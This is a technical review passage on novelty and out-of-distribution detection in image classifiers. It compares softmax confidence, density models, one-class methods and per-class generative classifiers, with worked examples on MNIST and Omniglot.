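Later layers respond to the patterns that distinguish the taught classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of these patterns, or contains them in unusual combinations, so its feature vector tends to be shorter and to align less well with any class. To show the effect on confidence, Pearce and colleagues assume that all weight vectors have length one and are evenly spread, and that *z* is equally far from every class except the best match. The confidence is then

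$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\exp\left[-\lVert z\rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1}+\cos\theta_{\max}\right)\right]}$$

where θ_max is the angle to the best-matching class. Some invented numbers for ten classes show how confidence can fall and still be high. A familiar image with a feature length of 10 and a cosine of 0.9 gets 99.96%. An unfamiliar one with half the length and the same cosine gets 95%, and one with half the length and a cosine of 0.5 gets 70%. A ranking would put all three in the right order, although 70% is far too high for an object from an untaught class.

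The arrangement of the weight vectors determines where the low-confidence areas lie. Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three MNIST digits and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images. The AUROC was 98.6% with ordinary training, 98.9% when they fixed the weight vectors in advance at equal angles, and between 69.5% and 73.6% with three deliberately poor arrangements. All the networks classified at least 99.2% of the digits correctly, so the difference did not show up in accuracy.

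They also tested which inputs produce the highest confidence. They reduced MNIST digits to 9 by 9 grids of black or white pixels, trained a network on them, and gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently all had some features of digits. But 81 pixels allow 2⁸¹ patterns, so the search covered a tiny share of them. A directed search can find exceptions, such as the images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved.

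In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a similar tendency in image and text models across eight datasets. They measured how different each test set was from the training data by how easily a small model could tell the two apart. Predictions on more different test sets were closer to the best answer a network could give without using the input. For a classifier, this answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training set, which is 10% each for ten equally common classes.

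Kang and colleagues trace this to the later layers. Activations from unusual inputs align less with the weights, so they shrink as they pass through the network, and the constant bias terms determine most of the output. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced an output close to each class's share of the training data.

These tests mostly used new styles, distortions and settings of classes the networks were trained on, so they are only indirect evidence about other classes. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, and say they can't yet predict when the tendency will hold. The tendency was far from complete in the CIFAR-100 network that Hein and colleagues trained without a confidence penalty, which averaged 61% confidence on noise, whereas predictions matching the class shares would have given 1%.

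### New objects with familiar features

A network can also be confident about a new object because it gives the object the same features as a familiar one. The last layer receives only the feature vector, so a dog and a cat with the same vector get the same logits. No score computed from the vector or the logits can then separate them.

Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Features that separate cats from vehicles can fit dogs just as well, and training didn't require the network to learn what separates cats from dogs. The dogs' feature vectors largely overlapped with those of the cats. Even a detector that used distance in feature space instead of the softmax recognised the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of only 0.537.

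Overlap is most likely when the new class resembles one the network was trained on. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, uses the term "familiarity trap" for the way networks tend to confuse such classes with the training classes, with high confidence. This differs from extrapolation because the input can be close to the training data.

*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) argues that Omniglot characters share many features with MNIST digits while noise images share fewer, which should make noise easier to detect. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's small network, however, confidence separated digits from Omniglot characters better than from Gaussian noise. Something besides visible resemblance evidently also affects a network's confidence.

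Sometimes the features do distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but the last layer discards the difference. In the linear example, the points (1, 0) and (1, 1000) get the same confidence because the second feature has no weight. *ViM* (2022) reports the same effect in a large ImageNet model, where part of each feature vector is perpendicular to all the class weights. That part cannot change any logit, but it helps to reveal unfamiliar images. A simple score based on the angle of the feature vector separated Textures from ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 0.955, better than scores based on logits. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that small weights have a similar effect, because they suppress features that don't help to tell the training classes apart but could help to recognise new ones. In these cases a detector could still use the features to recognise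 unfamiliar inputs, which is impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features.

### How much each cause contributes

Pearce and colleagues estimated how much extrapolation and overlap each contribute to detection errors. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar images. One detector used the entropy of the class probabilities, so it could flag an unfamiliar image only if the image's features lay closer to a decision boundary than those of most training images. The other fitted a density to the training features, so it could also flag images whose features lay far from both the boundaries and the training data.

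They attributed the second detector's advantage to extrapolation and to ambiguous training images that rightly receive low confidence. They attributed the remaining errors to feature overlap. The table gives both losses in AUROC points, where a perfect detector scores 100.

| Training set | Extrapolation and ambiguity | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| FashionMNIST | 9.7 | 1.5 |
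| SVHN | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The published table gives 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10, but the detector's AUROC of 89.3% and the average both imply 10.7.)

Pearce and colleagues conclude that overlap matters more than extrapolation, contrary to what many researchers assume. This holds on average and for the three sets of colour photographs, but on MNIST and FashionMNIST extrapolation and ambiguity matter about six times as much as overlap. The MNIST network was tested on images of clothing and on colour photographs. Handwritten letters look more like digits, so they could produce more overlap. The method may also exaggerate overlap, because it counts any error in the fitted density as overlap.

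In a second experiment, Pearce and colleagues adapted a network pretrained on the large ImageNet dataset to satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and bean plants, and the pretraining reduced both losses almost to zero. But these subjects are easy to tell apart. Li and colleagues tried a harder comparison by training a linear classifier to separate feature vectors of ImageNet photographs from those of the unfamiliar classes in ImageNet-OOD. This gave the classifier examples of the unfamiliar classes, which a real detector wouldn't have. Even with features from DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the largest model they tested, its AUROC was more than five points short of perfect. Some of that shortfall may not be true overlap between the two groups, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

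## How would a model of the inputs detect something new?

A classifier's confidence doesn't measure how close an input is to the training data, so generative novelty detection adds a second model that estimates p(x), without changing the classifier. The usual reference is Bishop (1994), *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*.

Bishop was concerned with industrial uses, where it is hard to show that a trained network will stay reliable in routine service. Inputs unlike the training data are an important potential source of errors there. His test case was monitoring oil flow in pipelines, which carry mixtures of oil, water and gas (*Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines*, 1995).

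A generative novelty detector fits a density model to the training inputs, ignoring their labels, and uses a density threshold to decide which new inputs to accept. If a new input's density is above the threshold, the detector passes it to the classifier; otherwise the system declines to answer. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) give the example of a threshold that accepts 95% of the training distribution.

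According to *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018), the reason to decline to classify an input in a low-density region is that the classifier probably saw too few examples there to decide reliably. Bishop also conjectured that the uncertainty of a network's output is inversely proportional to the density of the training data. *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* (Williams, Qazaz and colleagues) tested this on networks that predict a number rather than a class. The relationship held approximately for the uncertainty that comes from the network's weights, but only where data were dense, and random noise in the data contributed far more uncertainty there. They also found that one isolated training example could reduce the estimated uncertainty around it to nearly the noise level. A density model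 would still mark such a region as sparse.

### Two classes on a line

Suppose each input is a single number and there are two equally common classes. Inputs from one class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred at −2, and inputs from the other follow one centred at 2, both with variance 1. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, derives the correct class probabilities for this kind of problem. The log-odds, or the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities, are

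$$\log\frac{p(y=2\mid x)}{p(y=1\mid x)}=\frac{(x+2)^2-(x-2)^2}{2}=4x$$

and the density of the inputs is the average of the two bell curves:

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(e^{-(x+2)^2/2}+e^{-(x-2)^2/2}\right)$$

A density threshold of 0.052 accepts 95% of familiar inputs, those between about −3.65 and 3.65. The table compares this rule with answering whenever the classifier's confidence is at least 90%.

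| Input *x* | Log-odds | Confidence | Density | Confidence rule | Density rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.054 | decline | answer |
| 2 | 8 | 99.97% | 0.20 | answer | answer |
| 4 | 16 | 99.99999% | 0.027 | answer | decline |
| 10 | 40 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | answer | decline |

Although the classifier in this example computes the true p(y|x), it is more certain at 10 than at 2. The density at 10 is about 80 trillion times lower than at 2, so an input of 10 almost certainly came from a different distribution, and only the density rule flags it as new.

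But the density rule doesn't reduce errors on familiar inputs. This classifier misclassifies 2.3% of them, nearly all near zero, where the classes overlap. The density rule declines 5% of familiar inputs, but these lie at the outer edges, where the classifier is almost always right, so the error rate on the rest rises slightly to 2.4%. The confidence rule declines about 7% and cuts the error rate on the rest to about 0.6%. Bishop (1995) describes the confidence rule separately, as the "reject option", and recommends it for inputs where classes overlap. A system that has to handle new inputs as well as overlapping classes needs both rules.

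### What score does each kind of model give?

The density of a single number is easy to draw. A small grey image in the MNIST format has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so researchers use neural networks to model such data. These networks differ in what they can compute for a new image.

Autoregressive models, such as PixelCNN, give an exact likelihood. They predict each pixel from the ones before it and multiply the results:

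$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{D}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The product is extremely small for any image, so researchers usually report bits per dimension, which is the product's negative base-2 logarithm divided by the number of pixel values *D*. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. For images with 784 pixels, a difference of only 0.1 bits per dimension makes one image about 4 × 10²³ times more likely than another.

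Normalizing flows also give an exact density. A flow is an invertible network *f* that turns an image into a vector *z* of the same size, and training makes these vectors follow a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The density of the image is

$$p_x(x)=p_z(f(x))\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The determinant corrects for stretching. If *f* doubles a single number, then *x* = 0.5 becomes *z* = 1, where a standard Gaussian has density 0.242. Values of *x* are twice as close together as the corresponding values of *z*, so the density at *x* is twice as high, 0.484. Computing the determinant for a large network would be slow, so designers restrict the layers to forms that make it easy.

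A variational autoencoder (VAE) gives only a lower bound. It treats each image as the product of a hidden vector *z*, which a decoder network turns into a distribution over images. The exact p(x) is an average over all possible hidden vectors, which is usually too costly to compute. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes a distribution *q* of likely vectors for each image, and training maximises the right-hand side of

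$$\log p(x)\ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The expectation measures how well the decoder can reproduce the image, and the subtracted term (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) grows as the proposed vectors depart from the distribution assumed for *z*. The gap between the bound and the log density varies from image to image, so the bound can misrank images. An image with a log density of −90 and a gap of 10 scores −100, while a less probable image with a log density of −95 and a gap of 2 scores −97. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, report that a direct sampling estimate of p(x) has a clearer theoretical meaning than the expectation term alone but tends to detect anomalies less well.

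Reconstruction methods don't use probabilities. An autoencoder compresses an image to a short vector and restores it, and the score is the distance between the original and the restored version. This detects new inputs only if a network trained to restore digits restores other things badly. Reconstruction methods can miss inputs that are far from the training data. Principal component analysis (PCA), which *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) groups with autoencoders, compresses and restores with a linear projection. Suppose the training points have two coordinates and lie near the line where the two are equal, all within a few units of the origin. PCA restores the point (3, 1) as (2, 2), an error of 1.41. It restores (100, 100) perfectly, although that point is far from the data.

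A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no built-in score. It consists of a generator, which turns random vectors into images, and a discriminator, which is trained to tell those images from real ones. Nalisnick and colleagues left GANs out of their comparison because computing a GAN's likelihood is an open problem. One substitute is to search for the random vector whose generated image is closest to the test image and use the remaining distance as the score. Ruff and colleagues describe two versions. AnoGAN combines the pixel distance with a distance between the two images' activations inside the discriminator. ADGAN starts the search from several random vectors, adjusts the generator's weights for each and averages the distances. Both require a separate optimisation for every test image, and a familiar image will look new if the search stops early at a poor match. Later designs train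 an encoder to find the vector directly.

### Similarity without a generator

The simplest alternative is to measure the distance from a test input to its nearest training example. This distance is closely related to density, since it is usually smaller where the data are denser. With a thousand training examples in the Gaussian problem, an input at 2 would typically have a neighbour within a few thousandths, while an input at 10 would be about 5 from its nearest neighbour.

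For images, the obvious distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels, but it often doesn't match how similar the images look to people. Take a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background. Moving the line sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels, for a distance of 6.3. Erasing it changes only 20, for a distance of 4.5, so a blank image is closer to the original than a shifted copy is. Ruff and colleagues give a similar example, in which a white cat is closer in pixels to a dog than to other cats.

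One-class methods learn a boundary around the training data instead. Support vector data description (SVDD) looks for the smallest ball, with centre *c* and radius *R*, that holds most of the *n* training examples:

$$\min_{c,\,R}\;\Big[\,R^2+\frac{1}{n\nu}\sum_{i}\max\big(0,\;\lVert x_i-c\rVert^2-R^2\big)\Big]$$

The term for example *i* is zero if the example lies inside the ball and otherwise grows with its distance outside. Enlarging *R*² by a small amount adds that amount to the objective and subtracts 1/(ν*n*) of it for every example still outside. The ball therefore grows as long as more than a share ν of the examples lie outside. In the Gaussian problem with ν = 0.05, the result is the interval from −3.65 to 3.65, the same region that the density rule accepts. If the classes were centred at −10 and 10, the ball would also include the empty space between them, which a density threshold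 would reject.

More flexible versions can follow the data more closely. *Support vector method for novelty detection* (2000) uses similarities to a subset of the training examples to build a function that is positive inside the region of familiar inputs and negative outside it. The user sets in advance the probability that a familiar input will fall outside the region. Deep SVDD learns the boundary with a neural network.

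Ruff and colleagues present the case for detecting novelty without estimating the full density. A density model gives the boundary for every possible threshold, but a detector needs only one, and with limited data it is wasteful to solve the harder problem of estimating the density first. However, a density model also ranks all inputs, so a user can change the threshold later without refitting the model.

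### What the density rule assumes

The rule assumes that the density estimate is good. Classical estimators place a small bump of density on each training example and average the bumps, which works well when each example has only a few measurements. But the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each axis is divided into ten intervals, two axes give 100 cells to fill with data, and 784 pixels give 10⁷⁸⁴. Deep generative models are meant to avoid this problem by learning the structure that images share.

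The rule also assumes that novel inputs fall where the density is low. Le Lan and Dinh point out that there are infinitely many ways to choose a region that contains 95% of familiar inputs. In the Gaussian problem, a detector could meet this target by rejecting only a narrow strip around 2. The density rule picks the smallest region that meets the target. This is the best choice if novel inputs are spread evenly over the whole space, which Ruff and colleagues note many methods assume without saying so. Real novel inputs need not be spread evenly, and Nalisnick and colleagues found that density models assign higher density to several other image collections than to the images they were trained on.

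"Smallest" also depends on how we measure the inputs. Suppose we replace each number *x* in the Gaussian problem with the share of familiar inputs below it. The new numbers run from 0 to 1 and lose no information, but familiar inputs are now spread evenly, with density 1 everywhere. The inputs that used to be 2 and 10 now have the same density, so no density threshold can separate them. Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible change of this kind can also reverse the density ranking, even when the density model is perfect. They conclude that users need to state what they already know about likely anomalies, because density alone doesn't determine what counts as one.

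Finally, the rule assumes that familiar data are enough to set the threshold. They are enough to control false alarms. Given 1,000 familiar inputs that the model wasn't trained on, a threshold just above the 50th-lowest density rejects about 5% of familiar inputs. A threshold taken from the training data would probably reject too many. For example, Glow, a normalizing flow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on FashionMNIST, averaged 2.902 bits per dimension on its training images and 2.958 on new images of the same kind. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, did reuse their training threshold to detect epileptic seizures in medical recordings, but their model was a much simpler mixture of Gaussians.

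But familiar data give no information about how many novel inputs will pass. To estimate that, one has to assume something about the novel inputs. Smyth, in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, made the assumption explicit by adding an "unknown" class with its own density and an expected share π of all inputs:

$$p(\text{unknown}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,p(x\mid\text{unknown})}{\pi\,p(x\mid\text{unknown})+(1-\pi)\,p(x\mid\text{known})}$$

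The classifier's probabilities are then multiplied by one minus the probability of "unknown". Suppose that a tenth of the inputs to the Gaussian classifier are unknown and spread evenly between −20 and 20. The probability of "unknown" is 1.4% at 2. At 10 it is almost 1, and the two known classes have a combined probability of about one in a trillion. Inputs above about 4.9 or below about −4.9 are more likely unknown than known. If the range is ten times wider, these limits move out to about ±5.6, because the same number of unknown inputs is spread more thinly. Smyth calls the choice of a density for data of unknown origin "basically ill-posed", but argues that picking a threshold directly is no easier.

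Smyth applied the method to a 34-metre antenna that NASA used to track spacecraft. *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* had already described a density-based classifier for a similar NASA task. A neural network distinguished normal operation from three common faults, and a mixture of ten Gaussians modelled the inputs. The mixture used only two of the twelve available measurements, which Smyth chose because they seemed most sensitive to changes in the antenna. During one test, the system assigned about two minutes of supposedly normal data to the unknown class, and a later inspection found large disturbances in the sensor readings. Without the density model, the system labelled the problem as one of the known faults. The density model alone detected unknown states about as well as the combined system but was much worse at telling the known ones apart. When Smyth left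 known faults out of the classifier's training and then presented them, the combined system classified them as unknown every time.

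## Can one generator per class both classify and detect novelty?

Smyth's antenna system used a neural network to tell the known faults apart and a separate density model to detect unfamiliar readings. Another option is to use one generative model per class for both tasks. In *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017) present this as the natural remedy for classifiers that are confident on unfamiliar inputs. They tested it on handwritten digits mixed with Omniglot characters.

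### An ordinary classifier on the mixture

Wang and colleagues first tested an ordinary classifier on such a mixture. They trained a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filters across the whole image, on MNIST digits. They then tested it on MNIST digits and 31,460 Omniglot characters, resized to match. They had removed characters that look like digits, which is consistent with the test set having 1,000 fewer drawings than Omniglot's 32,460. They counted any digit label the CNN gave an Omniglot character as an error.

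Omniglot characters made up 76% of the mixture, which implies about 10,000 digits, the size of the MNIST test set. The calculations below assume exactly 10,000. A perfect system would answer 24% of the images and decline the rest. Any system that answered half of them would have a risk of at least 52%, because only 24% of the images are digits. The test is therefore informative mainly at low coverage, where the system answers only the images it is most confident about. Ideally, its risk falls to zero there.

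The CNN's risk never fell below 0.061 because the network gave its maximum confidence to 5,644 images, of which 343 (6.1%) were Omniglot characters. No threshold can separate images with equal scores, so the system has to answer all 5,644 or none.

Ties like these can come from rounding. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, a softmax probability rounds to exactly 1 once the top logit exceeds each of the other nine by a little under 20. If that happened here, the 5,644 images could still differ in their logits, and ranking them by logits might place many of the Omniglot characters below most of the digits. The 6.1% floor applies to softmax confidence as the network outputs it, and may be lower for a score computed directly from the logits.

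### Where the 6% comes from

The floor also depends on how many Omniglot characters are in the test. Let *a* be the share of Omniglot characters that reach maximum confidence and *b* the share of digits that do. Then *a* is 343/31,460, or 1.1%. If the other 5,301 images at maximum confidence are digits, *b* is 53%. Nearly all of those digits must have the right label, since a risk of 0.061 leaves room for only a few more errors. When Omniglot characters make up a share π of the inputs, the risk at maximum confidence is

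$$\text{risk}=\frac{\pi a}{\pi a+(1-\pi)b}$$

| Omniglot share of the inputs | Risk at maximum confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 76% (the actual test) | 6.1% |
| 99% | 67% |

Every row uses the same network and threshold. The risk would be negligible for a system that reads postcodes and rarely receives a foreign character, but if almost all of a system's inputs were foreign characters, two out of three of its most confident answers would be wrong.

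This also reconciles the result with that of Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose softmax confidence separated the same two datasets with an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of inputs, so confidence can rank well and still leave a noticeable risk when there are three foreign characters for every digit. In the test by Wang and colleagues, a digit was about 49 times as likely as an Omniglot character to reach maximum confidence, which is a good ranking. Those two acceptance rates alone are compatible with any AUROC between 0.53 and 0.99, so the CNN's 6% floor doesn't contradict a figure near 0.96, though the two experiments used different networks and their AUROCs may have differed.

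### Ten generators and a search

To build the generative classifier, Wang and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the ten digits. They made one version with GANs and one with VAEs. Each GAN turns a vector of 15 numbers into an image, and each VAE uses a vector of 10. They chose these sizes by cross-validation, which compares settings on held-out parts of the training data. The classifier handles a new image in four steps:

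1. For each digit class, it looks for the vector whose generated image is closest to the new image.
2. It records the pixel distance (L2 distance) between the two images.
3. It picks the class with the smallest distance.
4. It uses that smallest distance as its confidence. A small distance means high confidence, and the system declines to answer if the distance exceeds a threshold.

If *G*ₖ(*z*) is the image that the generator for class *k* makes from the vector *z*, then

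$$d_k(x)=\min_z\lVert x-G_k(z)\rVert,\qquad \hat{y}=\arg\min_k d_k(x),\qquad \text{confidence}=-\min_k d_k(x)$$

With the GANs, the search is an optimisation that adjusts *z* step by step. With the VAEs, the encoder proposes a vector directly.

Suppose a handwritten 3 is at a distance of 2 from the closest image the "3" generator can produce, 3 from the "8" generator's closest image, and more than 4 from those of all the others. The classifier labels it a 3. Now suppose a letter is at a distance of 6 from the "8" generator's closest image and farther from the rest. Without a threshold, the classifier would label it an 8, but with a threshold of 5, it would decline to label it. All ten distances can be large at once because, unlike softmax probabilities, they don't have to add up to one.

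The method also avoids the growing confidence on scaled-up inputs that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks, as long as the generators limit their output. The generated images then stay within the normal range of pixel values, so scaling up an image increases its distance from them and lowers the confidence.

The distance reflects only whether a class's generator can produce an image like *x*, whereas the class density p(x|y) reflects how often the class produces such images. If the "7" generator draws a crossed seven once in a thousand samples, a crossed seven still gets a distance near zero. This is useful for rare but genuine digits, but harmful if the generator sometimes produces images that aren't digits, because those also get a distance near zero.

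### Results on digits and on the mixture

On ordinary MNIST digits, the GAN version classified 97.81% correctly and the VAE version 98.35%. Wang and colleagues' baseline, a nearest-neighbour classifier that gives each digit the label of the closest training image, classified 96.91% correctly.

The generators' advantage over nearest neighbours shows that they do more than store their training images. Wang and colleagues show several digits that the nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong because the training set contained no similar image of the right class, although the VAE for that class could generate one. The CNN was still more accurate on digits than either generative version.

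On the mixture with Omniglot, the risk of both generative classifiers fell to zero at low coverage, but the CNN's did not. At higher coverage the CNN did better, because it makes fewer mistakes on digits. Wang and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches, using the generators' distance to decide whether to answer and the CNN to supply the label. The combined system's risk was at or below that of the CNN alone at every level of coverage.

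The combination gives the cleaner comparison because the same CNN labels the images in both systems, so any difference in risk must come from which images each system answers. At full coverage, both systems answer every image and are therefore identical.

Zero risk at low coverage is a limited result. At 1% coverage, the system answers about 415 images of the mixture, so it can reach zero risk by labeling 415 digits correctly and declining at least 96% of the digits. A user would also want to know how many Omniglot characters get through when the threshold accepts most of the digits. The CNN's tied scores add to the contrast between it and the generative classifiers, because they prevent it from answering fewer than 13.6% of the images. The generators' distances can take any value, so the generative classifiers can answer as few images as the user likes.

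### Does a digit generator draw only digits?

The method assumes that each generator can produce its own class and nothing else. Classification requires that the "8" generator cannot produce a 5, and novelty detection requires that none of the ten generators can produce a letter.

Wang and colleagues show a counterexample to the first requirement. For one handwritten 5 in the test set, the GAN for 8 generated a closer match than the GAN for 5, and the VAE for 6 generated a closer match than the VAE for 5. Other recent GANs that produce high-quality images, including the Wasserstein GAN, gave similar results.

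They contrast this with a 6 that both versions misclassified but neither could reproduce. Its confidence was in the lowest 5.5% for the GANs and the lowest 7.1% for the VAEs, so declining to classify the worst-matched 8% of images would have prevented the error. No such threshold catches the 5, because the wrong generator matched it closely and the confidence score can't distinguish this from a close match by the right generator.

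Kégl, Cherti and Kazakçı (2018), in *Spurious samples in deep generative models*, asked whether a model can learn to represent all digits without also learning to represent other symbols. They trained 187 autoencoders on MNIST, varying the number of layers, the size of the compressed code and other settings. They tested the autoencoders on new digits and on 91,853 handwritten mathematical symbols. An image counted as reconstructed if the absolute pixel differences between the original and the reconstruction added up to less than 50, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

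None of the autoencoders managed both tasks:

| Autoencoder | Digits reconstructed | Symbols reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| First to cover nearly all digits | 99.5% | about 30% |
| Best compromise | 95% | about 10% |
| First to exclude nearly all symbols | about 60% | 5% |

If Omniglot characters behaved like these symbols, the best compromise would accept about 9,500 digits and 3,146 characters from Wang and colleagues' mixture. A quarter of the accepted inputs would then get a wrong label, even if the classifier labelled every digit correctly.

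Most of the reconstructed symbols were still recognisable as symbols rather than digits. Kégl and colleagues checked this with a classifier trained to tell the two apart, which was wrong on only 0.2% of test images. The autoencoders had evidently learned to draw strokes and curves that also make up other characters.

Wang and colleagues suggest training the generators to produce better but less varied images. This would remove some of the unwanted images. But in the experiment by Kégl and colleagues, models that excluded more symbols also failed on more of the unusual digits, and a novelty detector built on such a model would reject those digits as unfamiliar.

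These autoencoders each modelled all ten digits. A generator trained on one digit has less to represent and might stay closer to its class. In *OCGAN*, Perera, Nallapati and Xiang (2019) trained an autoencoder only on images of the digit 8, but it also reconstructed 1, 5, 6 and 9 well. When they decoded points on a path between the compressed codes of two different 8s, some of the images resembled a 1. Training had put no constraint on the space between the codes of actual 8s.

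Another experiment measured how well models of a single digit detect the other nine digits as novel. AnoGAN, which searches for the image closest to the input that a GAN can generate, is the nearest equivalent to the GAN version of the generative classifier.

| Detector | AUROC for 1 | AUROC for 8 | Mean over ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnoGAN | 0.992 | 0.849 | 0.913 |
| VAE | 0.999 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
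| One-class support vector machine | 0.999 | 0.853 | 0.951 |
| OCGAN | 0.999 | 0.939 | 0.975 |

A model of a simple digit like 1 rejects nearly everything else, while a model of 8 is less selective. Perera and colleagues attribute this to the variety of shapes a model of 8 has to represent, which happens to include shapes from other classes.

OCGAN is designed to make a generator produce only images of its class. It limits the codes to a bounded region and spreads the codes of real images evenly over it. A discriminator penalises the decoder whenever a random code produces an image that doesn't look like the class. OCGAN also searches for codes that produce bad images and uses them for extra training. These additions raised the mean AUROC from 0.957 for the plain autoencoder to 0.975. The unwanted images are therefore partly due to how the generator is trained, but even OCGAN had an AUROC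 of only 0.939 when trained on 8s.

Using ten generators makes novelty detection harder, because an unfamiliar character passes if any one of them can match it. Suppose each generator accepts 2% of unfamiliar characters. The system then accepts 2% if they all accept the same ones, 20% if no two accept the same one, and about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰) if their acceptances are independent.

A deliberate search may also find images that fool a generative detector. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, trained an autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7 with a code of only two numbers, so they could map the whole code space and look for places where reconstruction was suspiciously good. They found a code, well outside the region of the training digits, that decodes to an image with some features of the three digits but no clear resemblance to any of them. The autoencoder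 reconstructed this image with an error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training digit. An autoencoder trained on 0 and 1 had a similar weak point between the two classes, with an error of 0.022 compared with 1.61 for the best-reconstructed training digit.

Bouman and Heskes did not find such points in every run. Whether the points appeared depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and they sometimes disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Bouman and Heskes also searched for these images deliberately, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they evolved images to fool ordinary classifiers, so the images don't show how often real characters would pass. But a generative classifier has the same problem even without such a search. Every image that a generator can produce is at distance zero from that generator's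 output, so any non-digit among these images could receive maximum confidence.

Evidence from adversarial examples, however, suggests that models of single classes can capture the shapes that people recognise. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a classifier from a separate model of each digit. Most of the altered images that fooled it had shifted strongly towards the boundary where a person would also start to see a different digit. But the attacks changed digits into other digits, so they didn't test whether the models could also represent letters.

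### Does pixel distance track class membership?

Even if each generator produced only its own class, the method would still need unfamiliar characters to be farther in pixel distance from the generated images than familiar digits are. Wang and colleagues give one example where this holds, an Omniglot character that the CNN classified with the highest possible confidence. None of the GANs could match it, and the smallest distance was on the order of 10⁻², compared with 10⁻³ for their example digits.

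But distance also depends on how much ink an image contains, regardless of its class. Suppose an elaborate handwritten 8 has 120 white pixels, and the best generated image gets 30 pixels completely wrong. The distance is √30, or about 5.5. Suppose also that an unfamiliar character, made of a short stroke and a dot, has 25 white pixels. If the "1" generator produces a stroke that misses five of them and adds four others, the distance is √9, or 3. Any threshold that accepts the 8 therefore also accepts the unfamiliar character. A separate threshold for each class would help with this example, because the system could require closer matches from the "1" generator than from the "8" generator.

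Wang and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of pixel distance and suggest trying other measures of similarity, such as a neural network that compares the shapes in two images instead of individual pixels. But they found that when the search looks for the image with the highest similarity score, it can end up with one that looks nothing like the test image and scores well only because of a flaw in the comparison network. This is the same kind of failure that fooling images cause in classifiers. Pixel distance is cruder, but a distance of zero always means that the two images are identical.

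### What if the search misses the best match?

The distance formula assumes that the search finds the closest image the generator can make. If the search stops early, as it can with AnoGAN, the distance comes out too large.

If the search overestimates the distance to a familiar digit, the digit may look new, or the system may choose another class whose search worked better. An overestimate helps the system reject an unfamiliar character. Suppose a GAN can draw a certain letter to within a distance of 3, but the search stops at 6 and the threshold is 5. The system correctly rejects the letter, but a better search would lead it to accept the letter. Good novelty detection with one search procedure therefore doesn't prove that the generators can't draw the unfamiliar characters. Testing that would take a more thorough search, for instance from many starting points.

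The VAE version may also miss the closest image it can generate. An encoder trained only on 8s learns where to place 8s, but its training doesn't determine where it places a letter. It may propose a vector whose image is far from the letter even though a closer image exists. The VAEs still classified digits more accurately than the GANs, and the VAE in the comparison by Perera and colleagues also did better than AnoGAN. These comparisons change both the model and how the vector is found, so they don't isolate the effect of either.

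The search is also slow. With ten classes, each image needs ten optimisations, or more than 400,000 in total for the mixture of digits and Omniglot characters. *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection*, by Zenati (2018), describes a detector that was several hundred times faster at test time than the only GAN-based method published before it. Detection can therefore be made much faster, but a generative classifier still has to run one model per class.

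### Would the training images alone have been enough?

A nearest-neighbour classifier follows the same rule as the generative classifier, but compares the new image with stored training images instead of generated ones. Its distances don't have to add up to one either, and they grow as an image moves away from the data. It could therefore reject unfamiliar characters in the same way, without training a generator or running a search.

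Wang and colleagues report the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy on digits but leave it out of their risk-coverage curves for the mixture, which include only the GANs, the VAEs and the CNN. The experiment therefore shows that a distance-based score can reject Omniglot characters that a softmax accepts, but not that the distance has to come from a generative model.

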